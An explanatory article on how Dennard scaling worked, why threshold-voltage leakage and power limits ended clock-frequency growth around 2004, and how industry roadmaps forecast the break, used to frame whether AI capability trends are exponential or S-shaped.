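# The end of Dennard scaling and the problem of telling exponential growth from an S-curve in AI forecasting

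## Exponential growth, S-shaped growth and the trends in question

Dennard scaling is a rule about transistors, the tiny switches that make up a computer chip. If a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink together, it switches faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. For about thirty years chipmakers followed this rule to make processors faster while keeping their power use manageable. Around 2004 the rule stopped working because one voltage in the transistor could not shrink with the rest. Clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, stopped growing as well.

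The first single-chip microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz (740,000 cycles per second), according to *CPU DB* (2012), a history of 790 processors by a Stanford research group. By 2002 Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3 gigahertz, about four thousand times as fast. In 2024 the highest peak frequency of any production processor was 6.2 gigahertz. Frequency therefore doubled about twelve times in the thirty-one years to 2002, but only about once in the next twenty-two.

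Several measures of artificial intelligence have also been doubling at a fairly steady pace, and people now ask whether the doubling will stop in the same way. Axios, in *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025), described OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as committed to building ever larger models in the belief that the models will keep improving. But it also noted that every real exponential eventually flattens, which leaves open how many doublings remain.

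### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double is its doubling time, $T$, and its value after time $t$ is

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T},$$

where $y_0$ is the starting value. Ten doublings multiply the quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million.

On ordinary graph paper such a curve hugs the floor and then shoots up, which makes it hard to see whether the pace has changed. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic plot, on which each equal step up the vertical axis stands for multiplication by the same number. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

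$$\log_2 y = \log_2 y_0 + t/T,$$

a straight line with slope $1/T$. As Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains, a straight line on such an axis means a constant growth rate. A slowdown appears as a bend.

Exponential growth can slow to a lower exponential rate instead of levelling off. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by a US expert committee, put the growth of single-processor performance before 2004 at a factor of about 100 per decade, or a doubling every eighteen months. For the years after, it measured and forecast a factor of about 2 per decade, or a doubling every ten years. Both rates are exponential, so on a logarithmic plot the history looks like two straight lines with a kink between them.

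The other way for growth to slow is along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that accelerates at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The point where it stops accelerating and starts to slow is called the inflection point. An epidemic is the usual example. Each case infects several others at first, but the spread slows as fewer people are left to infect.

The commonest sigmoid is the logistic curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a paper on the use of these curves in forecasting, write it as the solution of

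$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)y,$$

where $L$ is the ceiling and $k$ the initial growth rate. Without the bracket this is the equation for exponential growth. The bracket is a brake, and it acts in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90% of it. Solving the equation gives

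$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}},$$

with the inflection point at time $t_0$, when the quantity stands at half the ceiling and its growth rate has fallen to half of $k$.

Saying that a quantity on a logistic curve has passed its inflection point is a much stronger claim than it may sound, because it implies that the quantity will never double again. The inflection point is at half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,024 times the starting level, the quantity doubles nine times to reach the inflection point, then approaches a tenth doubling without ever quite completing it. The inflection point is therefore near the end of the growth when counted in doublings, even though it looks like the halfway point on an ordinary plot.

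The logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, but other S-curves can reach theirs at different levels. The Gompertz curve, another common choice, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling, so it has more growth left from there than the logistic curve does. A forecaster who fits an S-curve has to choose among these shapes, often before there is any slowing in the data to guide the choice.

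A plateau is a stretch in which a quantity that used to grow barely changes. It is visible in the data once it has lasted a while, but it doesn't establish a ceiling, which would have to hold at all later times. A plateau may end when somebody finds a new way to make the quantity grow.

### Transistors, speed and performance

In the kind of transistor that Dennard's rule describes, current flows through a channel of silicon with a contact at either end. A metal electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. The voltage on the gate controls whether current flows, so the transistor works as a switch whose two states stand for 0 and 1. To explain why such a switch can shrink so far, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares it in *The End of Moore's Law* to asking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The answer is still yes after the pile is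 halved, and the halving can continue until only a grain is left.

A processor keeps its transistors in step with a clock, an electrical signal that pulses at a regular rate. After each pulse, signals run through chains of transistors and must settle before the next pulse arrives, or the result will be wrong. The time from one pulse to the next is a clock cycle, which lasts a third of a billionth of a second at 3 gigahertz. Faster transistors let signals settle sooner, which allows a faster clock.

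People have used the name "Moore's law" for at least three different trends in this machinery.

Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that this number was doubling every year and expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years. Brooks points out that Moore's graph had only four real data points, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components from 1962 to 1965, but the forecast held. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, as the Computer History Museum records, and that version, usually stated for transistors, has lasted. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling time of 2.03 years.

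Even this count reflects more than the shrinking of transistors. In the 25 years or so after Intel released the 80386 processor in 1985, the area of a transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000. *CPU DB* finds that transistor counts grew by a factor of 16,000 over the same period. Manufacturers also made bigger chips, and designers packed the transistors closer together than the smaller features alone would explain.

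Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard of IBM set out in the early 1970s, describes how a transistor's speed and power use change as it shrinks. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) gives the figures for one generation of about two years. Engineers cut the transistor's dimensions by 30%, which halves its area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each one runs about 40% faster, but the chip as a whole draws no more power than before. Borkar and Chien call this "almost too good to be true". Moore's law covers only the doubling of transistors, so it did not guarantee the extra speed and constant power that came from Dennard scaling.

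Users want useful computing performance, which is how quickly a machine does the work they need. The National Research Council notes that people have traditionally judged this by how fast a computer runs a program that carries out one sequence of instructions. Benchmarks are standard sets of programs used to time a machine. On two widely used benchmarks, performance improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards.

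Clock frequency accounts for so much of performance that the committee's main chart uses it as a stand-in. But processors with the same clock frequency can perform differently, because some do more per cycle. Hennessy (2019), a Stanford computer scientist, described in a talk how designs went from needing four to ten cycles per instruction to completing four or more instructions per cycle, a gain of ten to twenty times with no change in clock frequency.

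Designers can also raise the clock frequency without faster transistors by dividing the handling of each instruction into more, shorter steps, so that less has to happen between one pulse and the next. The 80386 had two such steps, and a late version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty. *CPU DB* estimates that processors around 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz if clock frequency had risen only as fast as transistor speed. The rise in clock frequency therefore came partly from Dennard scaling and partly from a design strategy that used a great deal of power and that the industry later reversed.

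Software improvements also make the hardware trend harder to measure. One program in a standard benchmark set became 18 times faster on the same Intel hardware as programmers improved the compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions. A performance curve can therefore keep rising after the hardware has stopped improving. *CPU DB* reports that single processors kept improving after their clock speeds stalled, but that some of the measured gain comes from compilers.

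For decades, people outside the industry had little reason to separate these trends, because shrinking the transistor pushed all of them up at once. The National Research Council observes that "Moore's law" came to mean, at least in popular use, the expectation that computers will get faster. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, adds a still looser sense, that technology in general is accelerating. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* points out that Moore's original criterion included cost, which a count of transistors per chip leaves out.

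The loose usage became a practical problem in 2004. In 2000, a forecaster could have cited Moore's law to extrapolate either transistor counts or clock frequency. The forecast for transistor counts would have been very accurate, but the one for clock frequency would have been wrong by a widening margin within a few years.

### What AI forecasters extrapolate

Forecasts about AI also conflate several quantities. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input. It grows when companies buy more or better chips or run them for longer, even if the resulting models are not much better. In that respect it resembles the transistor count. Forecasting what models can do requires some measure of output.

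Test scores are poor evidence for whether AI progress is exponential or S-shaped. A score is usually the share of problems that a model solves, so it cannot pass 100%. Scores on any test that models eventually master will therefore follow something like an S-curve. They level off because few unsolved problems remain on the test, and the models may still be improving as fast as ever.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure without that built-in limit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete on its own with 50% probability. Researchers test the model on many tasks, mostly in software, for which they know or estimate how long a skilled person needs. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which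 it crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

(The curve that METR fits to each model's successes and failures happens to be logistic too. It runs over task length and not over calendar time, so it has no bearing on whether progress is levelling off.)

A time horizon can in principle double indefinitely, because tasks can always be longer. For this reason, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accept it as a suitable quantity for testing claims of exponential growth, though they dispute what METR concluded from it. But a time horizon measures performance on particular tasks, and treating it as a measure of general capability is much like going from "transistors per chip" to "computers get faster". *The economic alignment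 problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which charts the doubling times of several AI measures beside Moore's law, treats a doubling every seven months as AI becoming more than three times as capable each year. Doubling at that pace does multiply the time horizon by about 3.3 in a year, but completing tasks three times as long may not amount to being three times as capable, and the paper itself leaves open whether the trend carries over to real-world work.

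### What is in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that AI measures will grow exponentially forever. Scott Alexander, a blogger impatient with predictions of an imminent slowdown, grants that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander objects that the slogan gives no date and that people who invoke it tend to assume growth is about to slow. Ge and colleagues argue that AI may well plateau soon, but they call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either course.

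Sandberg and colleagues open their paper with a verse by the economist Alexander Cairncross: "A trend is a trend, / But the question is, will it bend?" For AI, as for clock frequency in the 1990s, most people would say that it will at some point. The harder question is how a forecaster can tell in advance that a trend will bend, and when. Clock frequency is a good first case to study because the engineers who worked on it had decades of data, published forecasts and a physical theory of the device they were shrinking.

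## How Dennard scaling worked and what stopped it

The theory began as a way to save design work. In 1970 IBM wanted a memory chip to fill the gap between its fast, expensive main memory and its slow, cheap magnetic disks. The target cost per bit was about a thousandth of main memory's. To meet it, the engineers had to shrink their transistors fivefold, to a channel one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) long. Dennard's manager at the time recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999) that the two of them decided to scale down a transistor they already understood instead of designing a small one from scratch. They reasoned that if the electric field inside the device stayed the same, the small transistor would be as reliable as the large one. A few days later Dennard and a colleague, Fritz Gaensslen, had derived the scaling rule and its limitations.

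### One generation, step by step

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues shrink a transistor by dividing every length, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, and every voltage by the same factor. They also multiply the doping, which is the concentration of impurity atoms that controls how the silicon conducts, by that factor. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so shrinking both together leaves the field unchanged throughout the device.

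The rule's effect on heat follows from a short formula. To change a 0 to a 1, a transistor has to charge the wires and gates connected to its output. The energy this takes depends on their capacitance $C$, which is the charge they take up per volt, and on the square of the supply voltage $V$, which is the voltage that powers the chip. Multiplying by the number of switches per second, $f$, gives the power:

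$$P = C V^2 f.$$

Now shrink every length and every voltage to 0.7 of its old value, which is roughly one generation.

- Area is length times width, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- Capacitance is proportional to the area of the charged surfaces divided by the thickness of the insulator between them, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.
- The square of the voltage falls to 0.49.
- The time to switch is the charge that has to move, $C \times V$, divided by the current. Capacitance, voltage and current all fall to 0.7, so the switching time does too, and the frequency can rise by 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times.

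The power of one transistor therefore becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.49 \times 1.43 \approx 0.49$$

of what it was. Its area has also fallen to 0.49, so power density, the power per unit of chip area, is the same as before. With twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, a chip of the same size does nearly three times as much switching for the same power.

Most of that saving comes from the lower voltage. The energy used each time a transistor switches, $CV^2$, falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, of its previous value, and two of those three factors come from $V^2$. Shrinking the transistors without lowering the voltage would save much less.

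The 1974 paper also tested the rule on real devices. The team started with a commercial type of transistor with a channel of about 5 micrometres and an insulator 100 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Its threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor switches on, was about 2 volts. They built a version five times smaller and measured current against voltage in both. The two sets of curves nearly coincided once they rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five, although Dennard and colleagues said the match was so close partly because of luck. The threshold voltage also fell fivefold. When Dennard presented the small transistor at a conference in 1972, many in the audience laughed at its 20-nanometre insulator because they thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit.

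The rule worked less well for wires. A thinner wire has more resistance, so signals along it don't speed up when everything shrinks. The 1974 paper lists this as a problem, and engineers spent the next decades working around it by keeping wires thicker than the rule required, stacking more layers of them and later switching from aluminium to copper. The threshold voltage problem was much harder to work around.

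### The voltage that could not shrink

A transistor below its threshold voltage is meant to be off, but a little current still gets through. Borkar (2003), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law*, compares this leakage current to a bad light switch that lets some current flow even when the bulb looks dark.

The leak comes from heat. The gate works by raising and lowering an energy barrier between the transistor's two contacts. When the barrier is high, the average electron can't cross it. But electrons at any given temperature have a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The number that do falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, which the threshold voltage sets. The National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011), a chapter of the committee report on the slowdown, gives a formula that for a switched-off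 transistor comes to

$$I_{\text{leak}} = I_0 \, e^{-qV_{\text{th}}/(\alpha k T)},$$

where $V_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold voltage, $q$ the charge of an electron, $k$ Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $\alpha$ a number around 1.3 that reflects how well the gate controls the barrier. The transistor's width enters through $I_0$. The exponent has no length in it, and the quantity that sets its scale, $kT/q$, is about 26 millivolts at room temperature for a transistor of any size.

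As a rule of thumb, leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold. (The formula gives tenfold per 78 millivolts at room temperature and per 96 millivolts at 100 °C, so the rule of thumb suits a chip that is running hot.) Suppose the threshold is 300 millivolts and the next generation shrinks it to 0.7 of that, or 210. The cut is 90 millivolts, and leakage rises by

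$$10^{90/100} \approx 8$$

times. Another generation takes the threshold to 147 millivolts and makes the leakage 34 times the original. Meanwhile the number of leaking transistors on the chip has doubled twice.

Leakage had been rising for decades before it mattered. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts. One generation's shrink would lower that to 560 and, by the same rule of thumb, multiply leakage by about 250, far more than eightfold. But a transistor with a threshold of 800 millivolts leaks only a hundred-thousandth as much as one with a threshold of 300, so even a 250-fold increase made no visible difference to a chip's power. A forecaster extrapolating total power from those years would have seen no sign of the problem in the data, though the formula already implied it.

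Engineers can change one quantity in the formula, the temperature. To control leakage by cooling alone, they would have to lower the absolute temperature by 30 percent each generation as they shrink the transistor, from 300 kelvin (27 °C) to 210 kelvin (−63 °C) in the first generation and 147 kelvin (−126 °C) in the second. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reports test circuits tuned to run at −50 °C whose product of power and delay, a measure of energy per operation, was about 2.5 times better than that of ordinary circuits at 100 °C. But the National Research Council judged that for most machines the cost of refrigeration would far exceed the gain. It also pointed out that transistors made from nanotubes or graphene would face the same limit, because they too control current with an energy barrier.

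### Why the supply voltage stopped falling too

Chipmakers could have held the threshold voltage constant and kept cutting the supply voltage, but this would have reduced speed, because the current through a switched-on transistor is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold.

A transistor with a supply voltage of 1.2 volts and a threshold voltage of 0.3 volts has a margin of 0.9 volts. If both voltages shrink for three generations under Dennard's rule, the margin shrinks in proportion, to 0.31 volts. If only the supply voltage shrinks, it falls to 0.41 volts and the margin falls to 0.11. The transistor then carries about a third of the current it would carry under Dennard's rule, and loses most of the expected speed. Manufacturers therefore kept the supply voltage up to preserve the margin, and gave up the reduction in power that had come from lowering $V^2$.

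Designers had some choice about where to stop lowering the threshold. They could lower it further and accept more leakage, or raise it and recover the lost speed with a higher supply voltage, which makes every switch use more energy. For a given speed, a setting between the two uses the least energy. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) calculates it for a simple circuit in the 90-nanometre generation. (Manufacturers name generations after a feature size, and this one reached the market around 2004.) The best threshold was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. Dennard's rule needs the two voltages to fall together, but by this stage the best threshold rose as the supply fell.

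A chip uses the least energy at a given speed when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the heavy leakage of chips in the early 2000s was therefore intentional, because less leakage would have meant more total power at the same speed. Borkar set the practical limit higher, at the point where leakage makes up half of all power and so equals switching power. The difference between the two figures has little effect on energy use, which varies by less than a tenth when leakage is anywhere from 20% to 100% of switching power.

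Manufacturing variation made the problem worse, because no factory can give every transistor exactly the threshold voltage that the designers chose. Dennard, Cai and Kumar put the spread at about 100 millivolts, which is enough for a tenfold difference in leakage between chips of the same design. Designers had to set thresholds high enough to keep leakage acceptable in the leakiest chips, and guarantee a speed that the slowest chips could reach. By the paper's estimate, a chip could have done the same work at the same speed with half the energy if there had been no spread.

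Because the limit was an optimum voltage, the decline in supply voltages slowed gradually, and the date of the break depends on the measure used. Horowitz and colleagues see the decline slowing from the 130-nanometre generation, in about 2001, and one generation earlier in the fastest processors. Dennard, Cai and Kumar conclude that lowering the voltage further would have raised total power at the 90-nanometre generation, which had a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts.

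The insulating layer under the gate also began to leak at about the same time. Through a quantum effect called tunneling, electrons can cross a thin enough barrier without having the energy to climb over it. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this leakage becomes serious when the layer is fewer than seven atoms thick. By 2006 the insulator was about a hundred times thinner than in the early 1970s, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar wrote that it couldn't get any thinner unless a new material succeeded.

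In 2007 manufacturers introduced a hafnium-based insulator, which gives the gate as much control over the channel as a much thinner layer of the old silicon dioxide. This let them make the layer thicker, which reduced tunnelling. Electronic Design's *Stanch The Bleeding Of Leakage Power At 65 nm* had predicted that new materials and processes would probably cure tunnelling through the insulator, but that designers would have to live with the leakage below threshold.

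### What follows when the voltage stays the same

We can repeat the earlier calculation with the voltage fixed, assuming, as Dennard, Cai and Kumar do, that speed still rises in proportion to the shrink.

| After one generation at 0.7 | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
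| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Power density | 1 | 2.04 |

A transistor with half the area of its predecessor now uses the same power, so power density doubles each generation. This counts only switching power, not leakage.

The fast Pentium 4 processors that Borkar described in 2003 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and used about 75 watts at 1.4 volts. A chip of the same size would need 150 watts after one generation on these terms, 300 after two and 600 after three. According to the National Research Council, air cooling can handle at most about 130 watts, and even that takes a massive heat sink and local fans. Continuing the old rate of improvement would therefore have pushed power past this limit in one generation.

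Even at a constant frequency, power density would rise 1.4 times per generation, because the energy of each switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value while twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that designers had to cut power by another factor of 1.4 in every generation to keep the power of a full-sized chip constant. Designers could still lower the supply voltage a little, leave more of the transistors idle at any moment, or make the chip smaller.

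Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that a modest cut in voltage would still let manufacturers fit four times as many processors on a chip after two generations, at the same total power, with each processor about 32% faster. Under Dennard scaling, each would have been twice as fast. The projection also assumed that manufacturers would control the variation in threshold voltage.

### The several sources of one trend

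The industry departed from Dennard's rule even before 2004. Under the rule, the supply voltage would fall in every generation, but it stayed constant for most of the period before 2004.

Early chips of this kind ran on 10 to 20 volts. In the 1970s the industry settled on 5 volts to be compatible with an established family of logic chips, and microprocessors stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s. Critchlow recalls that people discussed moving to 3.3 volts as early as the mid-1980s, but that systems and marketing staff strongly resisted because the industry had invested so much in 5-volt parts. Over four generations, engineers shrank chip features from 2 micrometres to half a micrometre without lowering the voltage.

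That is the constant-voltage case in the table, and power did climb. Typical chips went from one watt to several, and the last nMOS chips used more than 10. The industry reduced power by moving from nMOS circuits to CMOS. An nMOS circuit let current flow for as long as it held certain values. CMOS pairs two complementary transistors so that one is always off, and current flows only when the circuit switches. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS chip. Engineers had known about CMOS since 1963 but adopted it widely only in the 1980s, when nMOS chips were using too much power. The saving allowed another decade at 5 volts, but the industry could make this change only once.

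Voltages finally began to fall with feature size in the 1990s, though accounts differ on how fast. In 2005 Horowitz and colleagues described supply voltage as roughly proportional to feature size from 1994 until the 130-nanometre generation. The later data in *CPU DB* suggest that it fell only with the square root of feature size, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar find the same relation to channel length. The square-root relation has more support. It means that voltage fell to about 0.84 times its previous value in each generation, instead of the 0.7 that Dennard's rule requires. By the power formula, power density then grows by a factor of 1.4 per generation even if frequency rises only as fast as the transistors speed up.

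Clock frequency doubled in each generation, while smaller transistors alone would have raised it only about 1.4 times. Designers got most of the other factor of 1.4 from deeper pipelining, which divides instructions into more steps. The National Research Council measures this by counting how many basic gate delays fit into one clock cycle, which removes the effect of faster transistors. The count fell from 60 to 90 at the end of the 1980s to 12 to 25 in 2003 and 2004. By then, shortening the cycle further added little performance and a good deal of heat.

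Critchlow makes a similar division over a longer period. Clock frequency rose by a factor of about 3,000 in roughly 25 years. Critchlow attributes a factor of about 100 to better transistors and the remaining factor of 30 to everything else, including better circuits, the move to CMOS and improved architecture. That is nearly seven doublings from transistors and about five from other sources.

Those other sources of performance used a lot of power. Built with the same manufacturing technology, the Pentium 4 would have been about 6 times as fast as the 1989 i486 but used 23 times as much power, or about four times as much energy per instruction. Horowitz and colleagues find that power density rose 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, and they attribute the rise mainly to such efforts to raise performance.

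It could have risen much further. From Intel's 80386 to a Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller, supply voltage fell about fourfold and frequency rose 200 times. By the formula, power density should have grown by

$$\frac{16 \times 200}{4^2} = 200$$

times. *CPU DB* records an increase of only about 32 times. Designers had made up the difference with better circuits and with tricks such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal to parts of the chip that have nothing to do. Those savings had grown for years, but the data show them levelling off.

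Several processes thus produced the straight line of clock frequency on a logarithmic plot, and most of them were running out at the same time. Supply voltage was close to its floor, pipelines were about as deep as was useful, and processor power had risen from a few watts to the limit of air cooling. The threshold voltage explains why Dennard scaling ended, but only partly explains why frequency levelled off. Even if voltages had kept shrinking perfectly, frequency growth would have slowed from about 2 times per generation to about 1.4 once pipelines stopped getting deeper. Transistors kept getting faster after 2004, but designers mostly used the extra speed to do more work in each cycle, because that took less energy than a faster clock. Progress in transistor speed therefore slowed less than the plateau in frequency suggests.

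### The limit in the 1974 paper

Dennard and his co-authors knew that their rule would fail for device behaviour below threshold, which they described as "one area in which the device characteristics fail to scale". They attributed the failure to that behaviour's dependence on temperature and considered cooling as a remedy. But cooling would also have changed how easily electrons move through the silicon, which would have upset the rest of the rule. They concluded that engineers would have to accept the problem in devices at room temperature.

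Dennard and his colleagues worried about leakage because the memory they wanted to build stores each bit as a small charge behind a switched-off transistor, and a leaky transistor lets the charge drain away. Their paper does not cover the heat from leakage, which would have been negligible because the scaled-down transistor had a threshold of 0.4 volts and a microprocessor of the time held only a few thousand transistors.

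Knowing the mechanism was also not enough to predict when scaling would break down. Suppose an engineer in 1974 had known that thresholds would become uneconomic below about 180 millivolts, the figure Horowitz and colleagues later calculated for a 1-volt supply. The 1974 transistor had a 1-micrometre channel and a 0.4-volt threshold. If both shrank in proportion, the engineer would have predicted that the threshold would reach this limit at a channel length of 0.45 micrometres, and the industry reached features of about that size in the mid-1990s. The forecast would have been roughly a decade too early, because manufacturers kept their voltages higher than the rule prescribed and accepted higher power consumption.

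By the end of the 1990s the limit was much closer, but it was still hard to predict when scaling would reach it. In 1999 Critchlow named the threshold voltage as one of the basic limits on scaling, but added that circuit designers had learned to tolerate leakier transistors, so thresholds could go lower than had seemed practical a few years before. Critchlow expected silicon to reach diminishing returns at some point, but wrote, "When this will happen is not clear," about five years before the rapid growth of clock frequency ended.

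## What the chip industry forecast before and after the break

In 1999, the chip industry published a forecast of clock frequencies in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), its shared statement of targets and expected trends for the next fifteen years. The roadmap began as an American project in 1992. By 2001 it drew on 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, according to *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002). Later editions repeatedly revised the frequency forecast, so comparing the editions shows what the industry expected before, during and after the break.

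### The forecasts up to 2004

The 1999 edition forecast clock speeds well. Robertson (2001), in *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, lists its forecasts for 2001 through 2005 as 2.1, 2.5, 2.9, 3.5 and 4.15 gigahertz, which is growth of about 19% a year. Real chips were slightly ahead at first, since Intel was selling a 3-gigahertz processor in 2002 and a 3.2-gigahertz one in 2003. In a 2013 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Peter Kogge and David Resnick compared successive roadmaps with the fastest processors in leading supercomputers and found a reasonable match through 2004.

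The 2001 edition had a bolder forecast, with clock speeds rising from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 5.2 in 2005, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. That is growth of 32% a year up to 2005 and 17% a year after that.

The slowdown in the middle of that forecast was deliberate. *System Drivers* (2001), the ITRS chapter that sets out the processor model, treated deeper pipelining, which had supplied about half of the historical growth in clock frequency, as nearly used up. A clock pulse loses its shape if the cycle is shorter than six to eight gate delays, each extra pipeline step adds overhead, and basic operations such as adding two 64-bit numbers need a cycle of about 14 to 16 gate delays. The chapter therefore fixed the cycle at 16 gate delays from the 90-nanometre generation onwards and let frequency rise only as fast as the transistors improved. That generation reached the market in about 2004,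 so the 2001 roadmap forecast a slowdown at the right time but greatly underestimated its size.

Power was not among the reasons given. A few paragraphs later, the same chapter warns that processors built with existing techniques and the planned transistors would exceed their packages' power limits by a factor of more than 20 by the end of the forecast, but the frequency table did not account for this.

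Two other projections in the roadmap help explain how 28.8 gigahertz could look attainable. Allan and colleagues show the allowable power of a high-performance chip rising from 130 watts in 2001 to 288 watts in 2016, and its supply voltage falling from 1.1 volts to 0.4. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, a chip running at 1 volt uses about six times as much energy per switch as the same chip at 0.4 volts.

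### Tejas, and the forecasts after it

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next version of its Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a server chip built on the same design. Burt (2004), in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*, reported that Tejas had been due the following year. Intel decided instead to bring forward chips with two processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that this moved them up by 12 to 18 months, and linked the decision to power consumption and continued trouble making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres.

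The company's spokesperson described it more mildly, as "reprioritizing our resources", in Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* (2004). But The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* reports that Intel also acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", and that Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said "Classical scaling is dead".

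The next full roadmap was less cautious than the last. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) shortened the assumed clock cycle from 16 gate delays to 12, on the view that designers could now achieve it, and that change alone raises the forecast frequency by a third. The chapter did mention heat as a reason to avoid very deep pipelines, and it put the eventual power overshoot at nearly four times, but its frequency model did not cap power. According to the Sandia comparison, the figures published in 2006 implied 20 gigahertz by 2012, with growth of almost 18% a year.

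In 2007, the ITRS capped the growth it forecast for clock frequency. Its *System Drivers* (2009), which repeats that revision, explains that processor power had settled at about 120 watts because of the cost of packages, reliability and cooling. The revision reset the frequency for 2007 to 4.7 gigahertz and allowed it to grow by at most 1.25 times per generation, about 8% a year. The group forecasting transistor speed kept its rate of 17% a year. The two rates had been the same in 2005, but they diverged because a chip would now use too much power if its transistors ran as fast as they could switch.

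Even 8% was too much. From 2012 the roadmap assumed 4.3%.

| Roadmap figures | Growth per year | Doubling time | Frequency implied for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition, from 2005 on | 17% | 4.4 years | 16 GHz |
| 2006 | almost 18% | 4.2 years | 20 GHz |
| 2007 edition | about 8% | 9 years | 7 GHz |
| 2012 | 4.3% | 16 years | close to real chips |

(The 2012 values for the 2001 and 2007 editions are interpolated or extended from the published figures at the stated rates.)

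The Sandia chart shows real processors levelling off at about 3 gigahertz from 2004. Gropp, in *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, puts the practical limit since 2006 at around 4 gigahertz. A few chips exceeded that, such as IBM's POWER6 at 4.7 gigahertz, which the National Research Council suspected was an exception. From 3 gigahertz in 2002 to the record of 6.2 in 2024, growth since the break comes to a little over 3% a year, and even this is an overstatement because the later figure is a peak speed. The roadmap's last assumption was about right, but it came eight years late.

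Specialists were also slow to recognize the break. In a tutorial the year after Intel's cancellation, DeBenedictis, Keyes and Kogge (2005) described total power as off track but mentioned only "some hint of clock rate problems". A year later, Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, told a conference that processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years.

### The Red Brick Wall

Sebastian Nickel later investigated how far the chip industry had foreseen the end of Dennard scaling. He did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI and wanted to know how well experts forecast technology.

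The industry had seen the problem. Besides the 1974 paper, Nickel found a 1995 paper in which Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi set out scaling guidelines up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and concluded that leakage would stay fairly manageable until 2004. According to a standard textbook from the same year as their paper, power was becoming the dominant concern in CMOS chips and, this time, no replacement technology seemed close.

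The roadmap's tables mark a requirement in red when the industry knows of no way to manufacture what it calls for. By 1999, there were so many red cells around the 100-nanometre generation that the roadmap described a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further scaling by 2005. The 2001 edition moved the possible date up to 2003. Nickel judged these dates quite accurate, but found sources warning only that the wall might block scaling and none predicting that it would.

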